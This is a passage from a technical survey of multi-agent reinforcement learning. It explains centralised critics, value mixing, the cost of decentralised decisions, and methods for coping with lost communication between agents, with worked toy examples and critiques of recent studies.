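In that case, designers can treat each agent's copy of the vector as private information. The coordinator then relies only on what all agents are certain to share, such as the team's conventions and a synchronised clock, and prescribes how much each agent should trust its copy. In the two-door game without an opponent, the best prescriptions have the agents ignore their copies and use a fixed split.

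Losing a vector is more serious when agents have memory. The coordinator calculates each new belief from the previous one, so an agent that misses one update can have a different belief from its teammates for many steps, even if every later vector arrives on time. Recurrent policies have the same risk because each agent's memory depends on all the pooled vectors it has received.

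## Sharing during training only, and the cost of deciding separately

When agents cannot rely on receiving a shared vector, designers can use CTDE, which uses teammates' information only during training. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, traces the idea to theories of team decisions from the 1950s, in which a planner solves the whole team's problem and then gives each member its part. He divides the main methods into those that train local policies with a centralised critic and those that combine the agents' separate value estimates.

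### How a centralised critic trains local policies

The policies πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) stay local, while the critic estimates V(**h**) from the histories of all agents. Training repeats four steps:

1. The agents act in a simulator, which records their observations, their actions and the common reward.
2. The critic values the joint history before and after each action, which gives δ = r + γV(**h**′) − V(**h**).
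3. Each policy changes in proportion to δ times the gradient of log πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ). All agents use the same δ.
4. The critic's estimate V(**h**) moves towards r + γV(**h**′).

MAPPO adds a limit to step 3. It divides an action's new probability by its old one and ignores any gain from moving this ratio outside the range 1 − ε to 1 + ε. With ε = 0.1, if an action that had a probability of 0.5 turned out well, raising its probability above 0.55 brings no further gain in that round, so one noisy estimate can't change the policy much.

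In the two-bit game, suppose each agent names 0 with probability 0.9, whatever its bit. A critic that receives both bits learns that this team averages 0.81 when the bits are equal and 0.01 when they differ. Agent 1 holds a 0 in both of these winning rounds:

| Bits | Both agents name | Critic's estimate | δ | Agent 1's policy moves towards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.19 | Naming 0 |
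| 01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 | Naming 1 |

The critic's estimates are correct both times, but agent 1 receives the same input, so the two updates push the same probability in opposite directions. Over all rounds, naming 0 earns agent 1 an average of 0.45 and naming 1 earns 0.05. Training therefore pushes both agents towards always naming 0, which scores 0.5. Local policies cannot score higher than this, however good the critic is.

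A critic can, however, help identify which agent made a mistake. If the bits are 00 and only agent 2 names 1, the team scores 0, and the shared δ discourages both agents' actions even though agent 1 was right. COMA, an early CTDE method, uses a critic that also receives the actions. For each agent, it takes the value of the team's actions and subtracts the average value if that agent had drawn its action again while its teammates kept theirs. If both agents choose by tossing fair coins, the team would have scored 0.5 on average had agent 2 drawn again, so agent 2's action gets −0.5. The team would have scored 0 whatever agent 1 named, so agent 1's action gets 0.

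### Whether the critic needs everyone's information

In 2021, Lyu and colleagues compared training policies with a centralised critic and with a critic that receives a single agent's history. According to *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning*, they showed in theory and in experiments that centralised critics do not always help.

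The core of the argument is short. Let Q(h₁, h₂, a₁, a₂) be the centralised critic's value for two agents, and Q₁(h₁, a₁) the value from a critic that receives only agent 1's history and action. If both critics are correct, the second is an average of the first over everything agent 1 cannot observe:

Q₁(h₁, a₁) = E[Q(h₁, h₂, a₁, a₂) | h₁, a₁].

Agent 1's update multiplies one of these values by the gradient of log π₁(a₁ | h₁), which does not depend on h₂ or a₂. Both critics therefore produce the same update on average. But the centralised value also varies with h₂ and a₂, so updates that use it are at least as noisy.

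Suppose both agents in the two-bit game toss fair coins, and agent 1 holds a 0 and names 0. The local critic's value is always 0.25. The centralised critic's value is 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, so it has the same mean but a variance of 0.19.

This result assumes that both critics have fully learned the values of the current policies and that the training data come from those policies. In practice, critics lag behind policy changes. A local critic has to relearn its average whenever a teammate's policy changes, but the centralised critic in this example never has to relearn because the bits and actions determine the score. A centralised critic can therefore be more accurate during training and still give noisier updates, and which effect matters more depends on the task.

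Many systems give the critic the state of the world instead of the agents' histories. This can introduce a bias, because the state may not include what the agents have observed. Suppose agent 1 can first reveal both bits to both agents, which reduces the team's reward by 0.1, and does so half the time during training. The team then always wins if agent 1 revealed the bits, for an expected reward of 0.9, and wins half the time otherwise, for an expected reward of 0.5.

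If the state consists of the two bits and the step number, it is the same whether or not agent 1 paid, so the critic's estimate for the second step averages 0.75 in both cases. Paying then appears to be worth −0.1 + 0.75 = 0.65 and not paying 0.75, so training discourages agent 1 from paying for useful information. A critic that receives the histories can distinguish the two cases.

The bias comes from using V(s′) in place of the rewards that actually follow. MAPPO usually blends the two, with a weight λ on the actual rewards. With λ = 0.95, a common setting, the bias is small. The estimates become 0.89 for paying and 0.51 for not paying, so agent 1 learns to pay.

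### Value mixing

QMIX, the best-known method in the other family, has no separate policy network. Each agent learns an estimate Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) of how good each action is, and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. During training, a mixing network combines the estimates for the chosen actions into a team value, Q_tot. Q_tot is then updated towards the reward plus γ times the best Q_tot at the next step. VDN, an older method, adds up the agents' estimates instead of using a mixing network.

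QMIX's mixing network can use the full state, but Q_tot must never fall when an agent's own estimate rises. So if each agent picks the action with its highest estimate, the team also gets the highest Q_tot, and the agents don't need the mixing network after training. In the two-bit game, each agent's estimates still depend only on its own bit, so QMIX can't exceed 0.5 either.

### Recent tests of centralised critics

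*SAINT* (Landers, Killian and colleagues, 2026) tested a centralised critic in simulated traffic. The task was to set the signals at four closely spaced junctions, with 375 valid combinations, so that as many vehicles left each junction as entered it. Over five runs, MAPPO, which uses a centralised critic, performed worse and trained less stably than a factorised policy trained with ordinary PPO. Landers and colleagues conclude that a centralised critic does not produce coordination by itself, and that the policy must represent how the junctions' actions depend on each other.

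Missing information could explain MAPPO's result, because its policies used local observations when acting, as CTDE requires, while the factorised policy received the state of the whole road network. The researchers' own network, SAINT, also receives the whole state. It uses self-attention to relate the junctions to each other, but then draws each junction's setting independently, so it is a factorised policy too. In the best of twelve configurations, it scored −12,835, compared with −14,201 for the plain factorised policy. Both had the same information and drew actions in the same way, so SAINT's higher score probably came from easier learning.

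With many agents, a centralised critic may receive more information than it can use. *GTDE* (Li, Wang and Xu, 2025) gives each agent's critic information from a changing group of teammates. A network uses the agent's own history to assign each teammate a probability of joining the group. The method samples a group using these probabilities, combines the members' histories and passes the result to the critic. Each agent's policy still uses only local information.

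In StarCraft battles between teams of 20, the groups had 4.9 members on average. The table shows the percentage of battles won with each of the game's three armies:

| Critic's information | Zerg | Terran | Protoss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own history (IPPO) | 40.8 | 31.3 | 17.6 |
| All histories (MAPPO) | 50.6 | 45.3 | 26.6 |
| A learned group (GTDE) | 53.4 | 48.4 | 38.8 |
| Everyone, through GTDE's network | 50.3 | 46.5 | 39.1 |

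Centralised information clearly helped here, since MAPPO beat IPPO with all three armies. The last row shows that linking every agent worked as well as choosing a group with the Protoss army, so GTDE's advantage over MAPPO there did not come from choosing a group. The way the network combines the histories is a better explanation.

GTDE was also tested in a food-gathering game with 495 agents, where the usual centralised critic did not fit in the graphics card's memory. GTDE used information from about 104 agents at a time and earned 382% more reward on average than agents with local critics, but only 11.6% more than the variant that linked all 495 agents. That variant was also able to run at this scale. Both use sum pooling, so the critic's input does not grow with the number of agents.

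*TANDEM* (Saleh Abadi, Eck and Soh, 2026) addresses the *information gap*, its term for the difference between what the critic receives in training and what each agent receives when it acts. The paper argues that a centralised critic pushes policies towards behaviour that depends on information the agents won't have, as the bits 01 did for agent 1. If the critic is accurate, these pushes average out, but they still add noise.

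TANDEM uses one critic twice at each step. The first calculation uses the global state and gives an advantage Aᴳ for each agent's action. The second hides everything that the agent can't observe and gives another advantage, Aᵂ. If the two have the same sign, the agent learns from Aᵂ alone. If they have opposite signs, it learns from the mixture

A = χAᴳ + (1 − χ)Aᵂ, with χ = tanh(−AᴳAᵂ / m),

where m is a measure of how much the product AᴳAᵂ varies in the current batch. For example, if Aᴳ = 2, Aᵂ = −1 and m = 2, then χ is 0.76 and the mixture is about 1.3, so the centralised advantage prevails.

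Saleh Abadi and colleagues tested nine setups, in which agents searched for targets, took measurements with noisy sensors or fought fires. Without the critic, TANDEM's policies had the highest average return on eight of the nine. They scored 6.91 to MAPPO's 5.48 on the larger search map, and 290.1 to 251.5 in one firefighting setup.

The study's own experiments cast doubt on the information gap as the explanation for TANDEM's improvement. On the larger search map, a variant that learned only from Aᴳ scored 9.10, well above the full method. TANDEM also beat MAPPO by 41.16 to 39.19 and 48.00 to 42.40 in two control setups with no information gap, where Aᴳ and Aᵂ were identical. TANDEM's critic has a different architecture from MAPPO's, which may account for much of the improvement. Switching off the mixture, so that agents always learned from Aᵂ, significantly reduced the return in only one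 setup, from 290.1 to 272.6.

Each method also had only one training run per setup. The significance tests compare those trained policies over 100 episodes, so they do not show whether retraining would give the same ranking.

### The price of deciding separately

To measure what a team loses by deciding separately, researchers need to know the best score it could get with shared information, which is usually impossible to compute. The maintenance study that cites Lyu and colleagues uses systems small enough for SARSOP, a planning program, to closely approximate that score.

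Each system has four components, each of which is undamaged, badly damaged or failed. At every step, one agent per component chooses to do nothing, inspect or repair. Repairs cost between 30 and 90. Inspections cost between 3 and 8 and sometimes give the wrong result. Sending out a crew adds a fixed charge of 4, and the team also pays 750 times the probability that the whole system fails. A *series* system needs all four components to work, two intermediate systems need three and two respectively, and a *parallel* system needs only one.

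Each agent with a local policy receives four label entries and three probabilities, one for each possible condition of its own component. It does not observe the other components or what their agents do. SARSOP's policy uses the probabilities for all four components.

The researchers trained six methods with local policies, including MAPPO, IPPO, QMIX and VDN. A seventh method, DCMAC, gives its policy all the probabilities but still chooses each component's action separately. They trained each method ten times and used its best policy. The averages for the seven methods are:

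| Components needed | Near-optimal cost | Average cost | Extra cost | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (series) | 747.5 | 749.5 | 2.0 | 0.3% |
| 3 | 303.9 | 310.5 | 6.6 | 2.2% |
| 2 | 138.6 | 146.4 | 7.8 | 5.6% |
| 1 (parallel) | 50.4 | 55.6 | 5.2 | 10.3% |

The study emphasises that the extra cost, as a percentage, rises with every increase in redundancy, but much of that rise comes from the falling cost of running the system. In absolute terms, the extra cost is highest when two components are needed and lower in the parallel system. By either measure, it is higher with redundancy than in the series system.

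The best method with local policies in the parallel system was IACC-PS, which uses a centralised critic and shared weights. It lost 6.3%, while a rule-based schedule of inspections and repairs, optimised for the same system, lost 39%.

### Why redundancy makes coordination harder

In a series system, a failed component has to be repaired whatever condition the others are in, so its agent can usually decide well on its own. In a parallel system, the repair may waste money if another component works, and the agent can't observe whether one does. The agents also have to coordinate on which components to maintain. SARSOP's policy maintains components 1 and 2, which are the cheapest to repair, and lets the other two fail.

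Value mixing has an additional problem, which the study illustrates with a one-step game. Two components have failed, and the system needs only one. With repair costs of 1 and 2 and a failure penalty of 20, the rewards are:

| | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 waits | −20 | −2 |
| Agent 1 repairs | −1 | −3 |

For agent 1, repairing is 19 better than waiting if agent 2 waits, and 1 worse if agent 2 repairs. VDN gives each action a single value that doesn't depend on the teammate's action, so it can't represent both differences. If all four outcomes count equally in training, the learned benefit of repairing is the average, which is 9 for agent 1 and 8 for agent 2. Both agents therefore repair, and the team pays 3 instead of the 1 it would pay if only agent 1 repaired.

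QMIX is more flexible, but its closest fit assigns −2 to all three outcomes in which at least one agent repairs, so its values don't show that one repair is enough. QMIX could rank "only agent 1 repairs" first, but its values for the outcomes in which agent 1 waits would then each be off by about 9 points. The study therefore overstates the problem when it concludes that QMIX cannot represent the best joint action. In the four-component parallel system, QMIX lost 12.5% and VDN lost 15.4%.

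### Missing information and failed learning

A team can perform poorly because its agents lack information or because training did not find the best policies for the information they have. The maintenance study did not compute the best possible local policies, so its results don't show exactly how much each cause contributes, though they set some limits on the amounts.

DCMAC's policy receives everything SARSOP's policy does, and with that input, choosing the actions separately need not reduce performance. DCMAC still lost 6.8% in the parallel system because training failed to find a better policy. IACC-PS, whose agents observe only their own components, lost less.

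The result for IACC-PS shows that the best local policies lose at most 6.3% compared with SARSOP's policy. The six methods with local policies lost 10.9% on average, so more than 4 percentage points of that loss came from failing to learn the best local policies. Missing information may explain some or none of the remaining 6.3 points.

The policy that IACC-PS found coordinates the agents without shared inputs. Agents 1 and 2 each repair their component every five steps, at different times, and never inspect. Without inspections, an agent's probabilities change predictably after each repair, so the agent can use them to track the time since its last repair. Their repairs stay staggered although neither agent observes the other.

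A second test used the Climb Game, where information plays no role because the two agents have nothing to observe. In each round, each agent picks one of three actions. One pair of actions earns 11, but the team can lose 30 if only one agent picks its action from that pair. Two methods that learn a single policy over joint actions always reached 11 per round. DCMAC always learned a safer pair worth 7, and IACC-PS usually did. Separate policies could also have earned 11 by always playing the best pair.

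Learning one joint policy did not always solve the problem, however. In the parallel maintenance system, a network that chose all four actions together got stuck in four of its ten runs at a cost of about 53.8, roughly the same as DCMAC's best result.

The published losses come from the best of ten runs, so they probably understate what a team would lose in practice. MAPPO's losses in the parallel system ranged from 7% to 30% across its ten runs. SARSOP also stopped after 48 hours without proving its policies optimal, so the true losses could be even larger.

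### What centralised execution costs

A controller that chooses joint actions has to consider every combination. In the maintenance study, three actions for each of four components gave 81 combinations, and ten components would give 59,049. Sharing inputs does not by itself cause this growth, because ten agents that share all their information but choose separately need only 30 policy outputs in total.

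The number of inputs grows more slowly, but it can still become a problem. Li and colleagues simulated a battle between armies of 64 in which each agent contributes 877 numbers, so a network that concatenates one army's observations has 56,128 inputs. For small teams, the increase in network size is minor. DCMAC's policy network has 1,868 parameters, compared with 1,411 for the local policy network of IACC-PS. If the agents run on separate machines, they also need a communication link, and every decision has to wait for the last observation to arrive.

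Computing the best policy in advance, however, is harder for the decentralised problem. Bernstein and colleagues proved that this problem is complete for nondeterministic exponential time, while the centralised problem is in PSPACE. Amato adds that planning takes only polynomial time if every agent observes the full state. He explains these differences by counting the policies that a brute-force search would have to check. This explanation is misleading because the centralised problem can have more policies, even though it is easier. In the two-bit game, a central controller has 256 deterministic policies, while there are only 16 pairs of local rules.

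The centralised problem is easier because a planner can solve it separately for each combination of observations. Suppose each agent sees one of ten values instead of a bit. A central planner then has 100 combinations with four joint actions each, so it has 400 options to evaluate. With local policies, each agent has 1,024 possible rules, which gives more than a million pairs of rules, and agent 1's best action for any one value depends on agent 2's whole rule.

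These results apply to the worst case and to planners that need an exact optimum. They do not predict which kind of network will learn faster. The maintenance study shows that they are of little use for predicting performance in practice. When three components were needed, both methods that learned joint actions did slightly worse than the methods with separate decisions did on average.

### A cheaper centralised policy

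Xu and colleagues tried to get the benefit of centralised inputs without the growth. They took existing CTDE methods, kept their critics or mixing networks, and replaced only the local policy network. In the new network, a layer turns agent i's features xᵢ into

v(xᵢ) + tanh(u(x̄)),

where x̄ is the mean of all agents' features, and v and u are single-layer networks. The first term depends on the agent's own features. The second is the same for every agent, and the tanh function stops it from drowning out the first.

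The layer needs one extra set of weights, for u, so the policy has at most twice as many parameters as a local one. In practice the increase was 12–13% in a simulated warehouse and 20–47% on four StarCraft maps.

In the warehouse, four robots fetch requested shelves. If a robot can't see where its teammates are, it can't tell which shelf another robot is about to reach. The best policy trained with QPLEX, another value-mixing method, scored 23.2 with local inputs and 44.6 with the pooled input. On three of the StarCraft maps, the pooled input raised the win rates of both QMIX and QPLEX. On the fourth, where 27 marines fight 30, teams reached a 100% win rate with either type of input but learned faster with the pooled input.

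The pooled input also helped in a game where agents spread out to cover a set of landmarks, and the largest improvements came with eight agents. This result is less informative because Xu and colleagues had removed the agents' view of each other, which the standard game provides, so the pool restored information that the local policies would normally have had.

None of these comparisons fully separates the benefit of the shared information from the benefit of a larger network. A fairer test would keep the extra layer but feed it only the agent's own features. Even so, the warehouse score nearly doubled with about 12% more parameters, which suggests that the shared information mattered.

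The new policies depend on that information whenever they act. Their networks have two pooling layers and a recurrent layer that handles each agent's memory separately. If each robot ran its own copy of the network on a separate machine, the robots would have to exchange features twice before every action.

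## What happens when the shared input is lost

A policy that takes a shared input still needs a value for it when a link fails, and the simplest substitute is zero. In the two-bit game, a team with full information learns to name b₁ ⊕ b₂. If agent 1 loses b₂ and receives 0 instead, it computes b₁ ⊕ 0 = b₁ and names its own bit. Agent 2 likewise names b₂ when it loses b₁.

| Bits | Correct answer | Agent 1 names | Agent 2 names | Score |
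|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The team averages 0.25, half of what it would get from local policies that always name 0. Each agent acts on the zero filled into its slot as if it were the true value. That zero is right half the time, and the team wins only if both agents' zeros are right. Filling the slots with ones or random bits also gives 0.25.

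The agents do better if each assumes that its teammate's bit equals its own. Agent 1 then computes b₁ ⊕ b₁ = 0 and agent 2 computes b₂ ⊕ b₂ = 0, so both always name 0 and the team is back at 0.5. This guess is no more accurate than the others, but now both agents are right in the same rounds.

Larger tasks add two difficulties. A zero used in place of a missing report may also be a real value, such as the position of a teammate at the centre of the map. And if a policy receives fresh reports at every step during training, the training does little to teach it to remember them, even if it has a memory.

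How much reward a team loses without messages depends on how much it needed them. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) measured this loss on simulated bodies whose joints were divided among several agents. The agents exchanged messages while training inside a learned model of the world, but acted without them in every real episode. After a million steps, the reward for a running two-legged body called HalfCheetah was 982, compared with 2,527 for agents that kept their messages. On a four-legged body, the reward was 19% lower with two agents, which is within the variation between runs, and did not drop with four. The study did not train a team entirely without messages, so its results don't establish whether these policies did worse than purely local ones.

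### What a missing agent does to a pool

A pooling function accepts inputs from any number of agents, so it can leave out the absent ones. Many implementations enter zeros for them instead, and whether this changes the result depends on the pooling function.

Under max-pooling, zeros in place of missing features can't raise the maximum if the features are never negative. In the earlier example with three agents, agents 2 and 3 see an enemy. If agent 3's features go missing, the maximum for "sees an enemy" is still 1 because of agent 2. If agent 2's go missing as well, the maximum falls to 0, and the remaining agent can't tell whether the features are missing or nobody sees an enemy.

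Negative features need more care, because a zero entered for an absent agent exceeds them all. If the feature is minus health, for example, the maximum becomes 0, which indicates a teammate with no health left. The pool has to exclude the absent agent or use a number below any real value in its place.

When an agent's input is lost, mean pooling has to divide the sum by the number of agents still present. For example, three agents with healths of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.6 have an average of 0.57. Without agent 3, the sum is 1.1, which gives 0.55 when divided by two but 0.37 when divided by three. Even with the correct divisor, the average can be biased if losses are not random. If agents tend to lose contact when they are far away and under attack, the average health of the others will be too high. In attention pooling, a zero vector in place of the absent agent still receives part of the total weight,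 so that agent has to be removed before the softmax.

In the two-bit game, these details decide whether an isolated team keeps the local score of 0.5:

| Shared input | Both links work | Both links fail |
|---|---|---|
| Max of b, zeros for the absent agent | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Max of (b, 1 − b), zeros for the absent agent | 1 | 0.5 |
| Mean of b, always divided by 2 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Mean of b, divided by the number present | 1 | 0.5 |

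In the rows that end in 0.5, an isolated agent gets the same pooled vector as if both agents held the same bit, so it names 0. Leaving agents out of a mean amounts to assuming they are like the average of the remaining agents. That happens to be a good assumption in this game, but other tasks may need a different one.

### Hybrid execution

A designer who knows how often links fail can train a team for that failure rate. *Centralized Training with Hybrid Execution in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Santos, Carvalho and colleagues, considers the harder case in which nobody knows the rate. In *hybrid execution*, agents act without knowing in advance how much they will be able to share, which can be anything from nothing to everything.

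The model adds the communication matrix described earlier, C, to a Dec-POMDP. Before the agents act, nature draws C from an unknown distribution μ, and the team's performance is the average

J_μ(π) = E_{C∼μ}[J(π; C)],

where J(π; C) is the expected return of the policies π under matrix C. For any one known matrix, the problem reduces to an ordinary Dec-POMDP in which some observations include teammates' reports, and standard methods apply. The difficulty is to find policies that do well across many matrices.

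Suppose each link in the two-bit game works independently with probability p, and missing bits are replaced with zeros. An agent trained on complete inputs is right if its teammate's bit arrives or if the lost bit was 0, which has probability (1 + p)/2. The team therefore scores ((1 + p)/2)². This exceeds 0.5 only when p is above 0.41, so with less reliable links the team would do better to ignore its shared inputs.

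### Six tasks with unreliable sharing

Santos and colleagues tested hybrid execution on six simulated tasks:

- In Speaker-Listener, a stationary speaker knows which target a moving listener has to reach.
- In HearSee, two agents have to reach a landmark. One knows where the landmark is but not where it is itself. The other knows both agents' positions but not the landmark's.
- In SpreadXY-2, two agents have to cover two landmarks without colliding. One observes both agents' horizontal positions and the other their vertical positions.
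- SpreadXY-4 has two such pairs and four landmarks.
- In SpreadBlindfold, three agents have to cover three landmarks without observing each other.
- In Level-Based Foraging, two agents with a short range of vision have to collect food together on a 15 × 15 grid.

The experiments used four learning algorithms: QMIX, IPPO, MAPPO and IQL (in which each agent independently learns the values of its own actions). Each combination had three training runs, with 100 test episodes per run. A single sharing probability, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 for each episode, applied to all links, except that every observation arrived at the first step.

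The table shows average returns with QMIX, where higher is better. "Zero-filled" policies were trained on complete inputs and received zeros in place of missing observations during testing. The last column shows returns for a team whose links never failed.

| Task | Local inputs | Zero-filled | Dropout | Dropout and flags | Prediction (MARO) | Full sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker-Listener | −24.9 | −40.5 | −25.2 | −25.2 | −25.1 | −23.9 |
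| HearSee | −62.2 | −67.4 | −29.2 | −29.1 | −28.8 | −23.6 |
| SpreadXY-2 | −177.8 | −201.2 | −157.2 | −154.5 | −145.7 | −138.6 |
| SpreadXY-4 | −1,132.6 | −1,146.4 | −1,024.6 | −1,014.0 | −850.0 | −796.9 |
| SpreadBlindfold | −416.1 | −407.3 | −401.4 | −398.3 | −382.3 | −376.4 |
| Foraging | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.68 |

Although half the observations arrived on average, the zero-filled policies did worse than local ones on five of the six tasks. The difference on one of these, SpreadXY-4, was within the margin of error. In Speaker-Listener, local policies did almost as well as those with full sharing, probably because the standard task already lets the speaker send signals to the listener.

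In HearSee, zero-filled inputs can also be better than none. With IQL, the zero-filled policies scored −64.0 and the local ones −114.5. With IPPO, they scored −81.8 and −114.1, though the local runs varied widely. Neither agent has enough information on its own to steer towards the landmark, so occasional reports are useful even to a policy that handles their absence badly. With QMIX and MAPPO, the local policies were slightly better, so the result depends on the learning algorithm as well as the task.

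Sharing brought no clear gain on some standard benchmarks, which Santos and colleagues left out of the main comparison. In the usual version of the landmark task, each agent already observes all the others, and QMIX scored −380.2 with local inputs and −373.8 with full sharing. In the original foraging task, the scores were 0.31 and 0.34. Agents there report positions relative to themselves, so "food two cells to the left" is of little use to a teammate that doesn't know where the sender is. The researchers switched to absolute positions, but on a smaller 8 × 8 grid the agents collected nearly all the food with or without sharing. The six tasks in the table are therefore ones where sharing should matter, and they don't show how often it matters in general.

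### Dropout during training

*Message dropout* prepares a policy for failures by causing them in training. Santos and colleagues adapted it from a 2019 method by Kim and colleagues. It works as follows:

1. Draw a sharing probability p between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each teammate's observation with zeros with probability 1 − p.
3. Update the policy as usual, using the incomplete input.

The policy can then learn a fallback. In the two-bit game, it would learn to avoid naming its own bit when the links are down, because doing so loses too often. The procedure needs no extra network and no extra computation when the agents act.

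Dropout makes training harder because one network has to learn good behaviour for every combination of missing inputs and trains less on each. Compared with zero-filling, dropout raised the foraging score from 0.25 to 0.58 with QMIX, but lowered it from 0.30 to 0.03 with IPPO and from 0.31 to 0.02 with MAPPO. The IPPO and MAPPO teams barely learned the task.

### Flags for missing inputs

An agent that receives a 0 may not know whether its teammate reported a 0 or the report got lost. A *missing-input flag* resolves this with one extra binary input per teammate, which is 1 if the observation arrived and 0 if not. The flag adds negligible computation, but the policy has to train with missing inputs to learn what the flag means.

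The value of a flag can be calculated exactly in the two-bit game with independent links:

| Probability p that a link works | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on complete inputs, zeros for missing bits | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Best rules without flags | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Best rules with flags | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 1 |

With flags, the best rule for every p is to name the exclusive-or if the teammate's bit arrives and 0 if it doesn't. Without flags, the best rule changes at p = 0.5. When p is above 0.5, the agents should treat every 0 they receive as the teammate's actual bit. When p is below 0.5, they should name 1 unless they hold a 1 and receive a 1. Under hybrid execution the agents don't know p, so a rule that is best for every p is worth more than the small gains in the table suggest.

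In Santos and colleagues' experiments, flags marking missing observations improved MAPPO's score on SpreadXY-2 from −181.1 to −163.5, but made little difference on most tasks with QMIX. One likely reason is that real positions and velocities are rarely all exactly zero, so a network can detect a missing, zero-filled observation without a flag.

Neither dropout nor flags can bring back the information itself. When no bits get through, the limit in the two-bit game is still 0.5.

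### Predicting absent observations

MARO, the method that Santos and colleagues proposed, keeps the policy that trained on complete inputs and tries to fill the gaps with something better than zeros:

1. During training, the policies always receive every agent's observation.
2. Alongside them, a recurrent network learns to predict how each observation will change by the next step. Its input is the current joint observation and a summary of the past.
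3. When the team acts, each agent runs its own copy of this network. It uses the real observations that arrive and fills in predictions for the rest.
4. The completed joint observation goes to the policy, and also back into the predictor for the next step.

Every agent has to run the predictor as an additional network, and the predictor's input grows with team size. But the policies do not need training with failures.

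MARO matched or beat the alternatives in 22 of the 24 combinations of task and algorithm. The tasks suit it well because landmarks don't move, so an agent that received a landmark's position at the first step can keep using it, and a moving agent's next position can be predicted closely from its last position and velocity. The outages were also short in many episodes. If each observation is lost independently half the time, an outage lasts two steps on average.

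The two exceptions were foraging with IQL and with QMIX, where MARO also scored below the local policies. Santos and colleagues suggest that the policies had never had to rely almost entirely on predictions during training. They therefore tried a version that replaced some observations with predictions during training. This raised the foraging score with QMIX from 0.44 to 0.60, but lowered it with MAPPO from 0.38 to 0.09. They recommend choosing between the two versions for each task.

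Kafadar, Özaltun and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Aware Prediction for Robust Multi-Agent Coordination Under Communication Loss*, examined what happens to MARO when sharing stops completely. They argue that its predictor wastes capacity on random exploratory moves and on habits that the policies later abandon. Their version gives each training example a weight of

w = max(0, 1 + λÂ),

where Â is the critic's estimate of how much better the team's action turned out than expected and λ is 1. The weights are then rescaled to average 1 within a batch. Examples with Â = 0.5 count 1.5 times before rescaling, and those with Â below −1 don't count at all.

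With MAPPO, the average returns on HearSee were:

| Sharing probability | Standard predictor | Weighted predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −102.6 | −37.5 |
| 0.2 | −35.9 | −26.3 |
| 1 | −24.4 | −24.3 |

Without sharing, the standard predictor did worse than the local MAPPO policies, which averaged −70.5 in the 2022 experiments, though the two studies used somewhat different settings. The weighted predictor also did better on SpreadXY-2 and SpreadXY-4. On the other two tasks, neither predictor's performance fell when sharing stopped.

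The weights may not be the only cause of this improvement. The standard predictor trained on batches of 32 from a store of 5,000 past examples, while the weighted one trained on the same fresh batches of ten as the policies. Fresher examples would also help a predictor keep up with changing policies. A fairer test would train both predictors on the same batches.

A predictor can't recover missing information unless it can be inferred from earlier inputs. The two-bit game has no earlier inputs, so the best average prediction of a missing bit is 0.5, a value the policy never received in training. Prediction can also lead agents to break a tie differently, because each one fills in different missing inputs.

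### When nine messages in ten are lost

In *Retrofitting Multi-Agent Systems for Harsh Communication Environments via Latent Dynamics Prediction*, Hu, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested prediction under much heavier losses. Their agents play StarCraft battles and, at every step, send each other a compressed summary of their situation and their last action. The researchers trained the teams with every message arriving, then froze their weights and dropped 90% of the messages, so an outage lasted ten steps on average.

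Their module, Herald, runs on each agent and predicts the lost messages from earlier ones and from those that still arrive. It also outputs a confidence for each prediction, which controls how much the agent relies on it. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 battles won:

| Battle | No losses | Herald | MARO | Reuse last message | Leave lost messages out | Discard all messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
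| 8 marines a side | 81.8 | 79.2 | 76.0 | 76.3 | 74.3 | 51.6 |
| 5 mixed units a side | 80.8 | 79.3 | 51.2 | 61.4 | 61.9 | 50.6 |
| 3 stalkers against 3 zealots | 93.0 | 91.6 | 84.5 | 74.0 | 81.4 | 70.9 |
| 5 marines against 6 | 39.3 | 30.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 8.8 | 2.5 |
| 6 zealots in a corridor | 57.9 | 52.5 | 41.6 | 16.5 | 13.5 | 6.1 |

On average, Herald kept 92.1% of the win rate achieved when no messages were lost, but it kept only 77% when five marines fought six. In that battle, reusing the last message or filling gaps with MARO's predictions was worse than discarding every message. An outdated message can evidently do more harm than a missing one, because the agent acts on it as if it were true.

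The comparison is somewhat unfavourable to MARO, which normally trains its predictor alongside the policies but here had to train it on a frozen team, as Herald did. The last column also does not show what local policies could achieve, because those teams had learned with messages. Hu and colleagues tested only one trained team per battle, so their results don't show the variation between training runs.

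### Distilling a teacher into students

Herald learns by *distillation*, in which a student model learns to reproduce the outputs of a teacher model. The teacher is the frozen team with all its messages, and the student is the module that predicts lost messages. Herald first learned from 240 recorded episodes in which the team had every message. It then learned from another 240 in which it was predicting the lost messages, because its mistakes led the team into situations that the first recordings did not contain. Skipping this second stage reduced the win rate in the corridor by 5 percentage points.

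Distillation can also remove the need for a link altogether. The teacher is then a policy that receives all observations, and the students are local policies:

1. Train the teacher with complete inputs.
2. Let the team act in a simulator, and record the teacher's action probabilities for each agent at every step.
3. Train each student to produce the same probabilities from its own history alone.
4. Let the students act, record what the teacher would have done in the situations they reach, and train them on those too.

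Teacher-student distillation requires two rounds of training and a simulator that supplies every agent's observations. Afterwards, the students need neither the teacher nor a communication link, but they can't benefit from a link even when it works.

A student can't copy decisions that depend on information it lacks. At best, it learns the teacher's average behaviour over everything it can't observe:

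πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) = E[π_teacher(aᵢ | **h**) | hᵢ].

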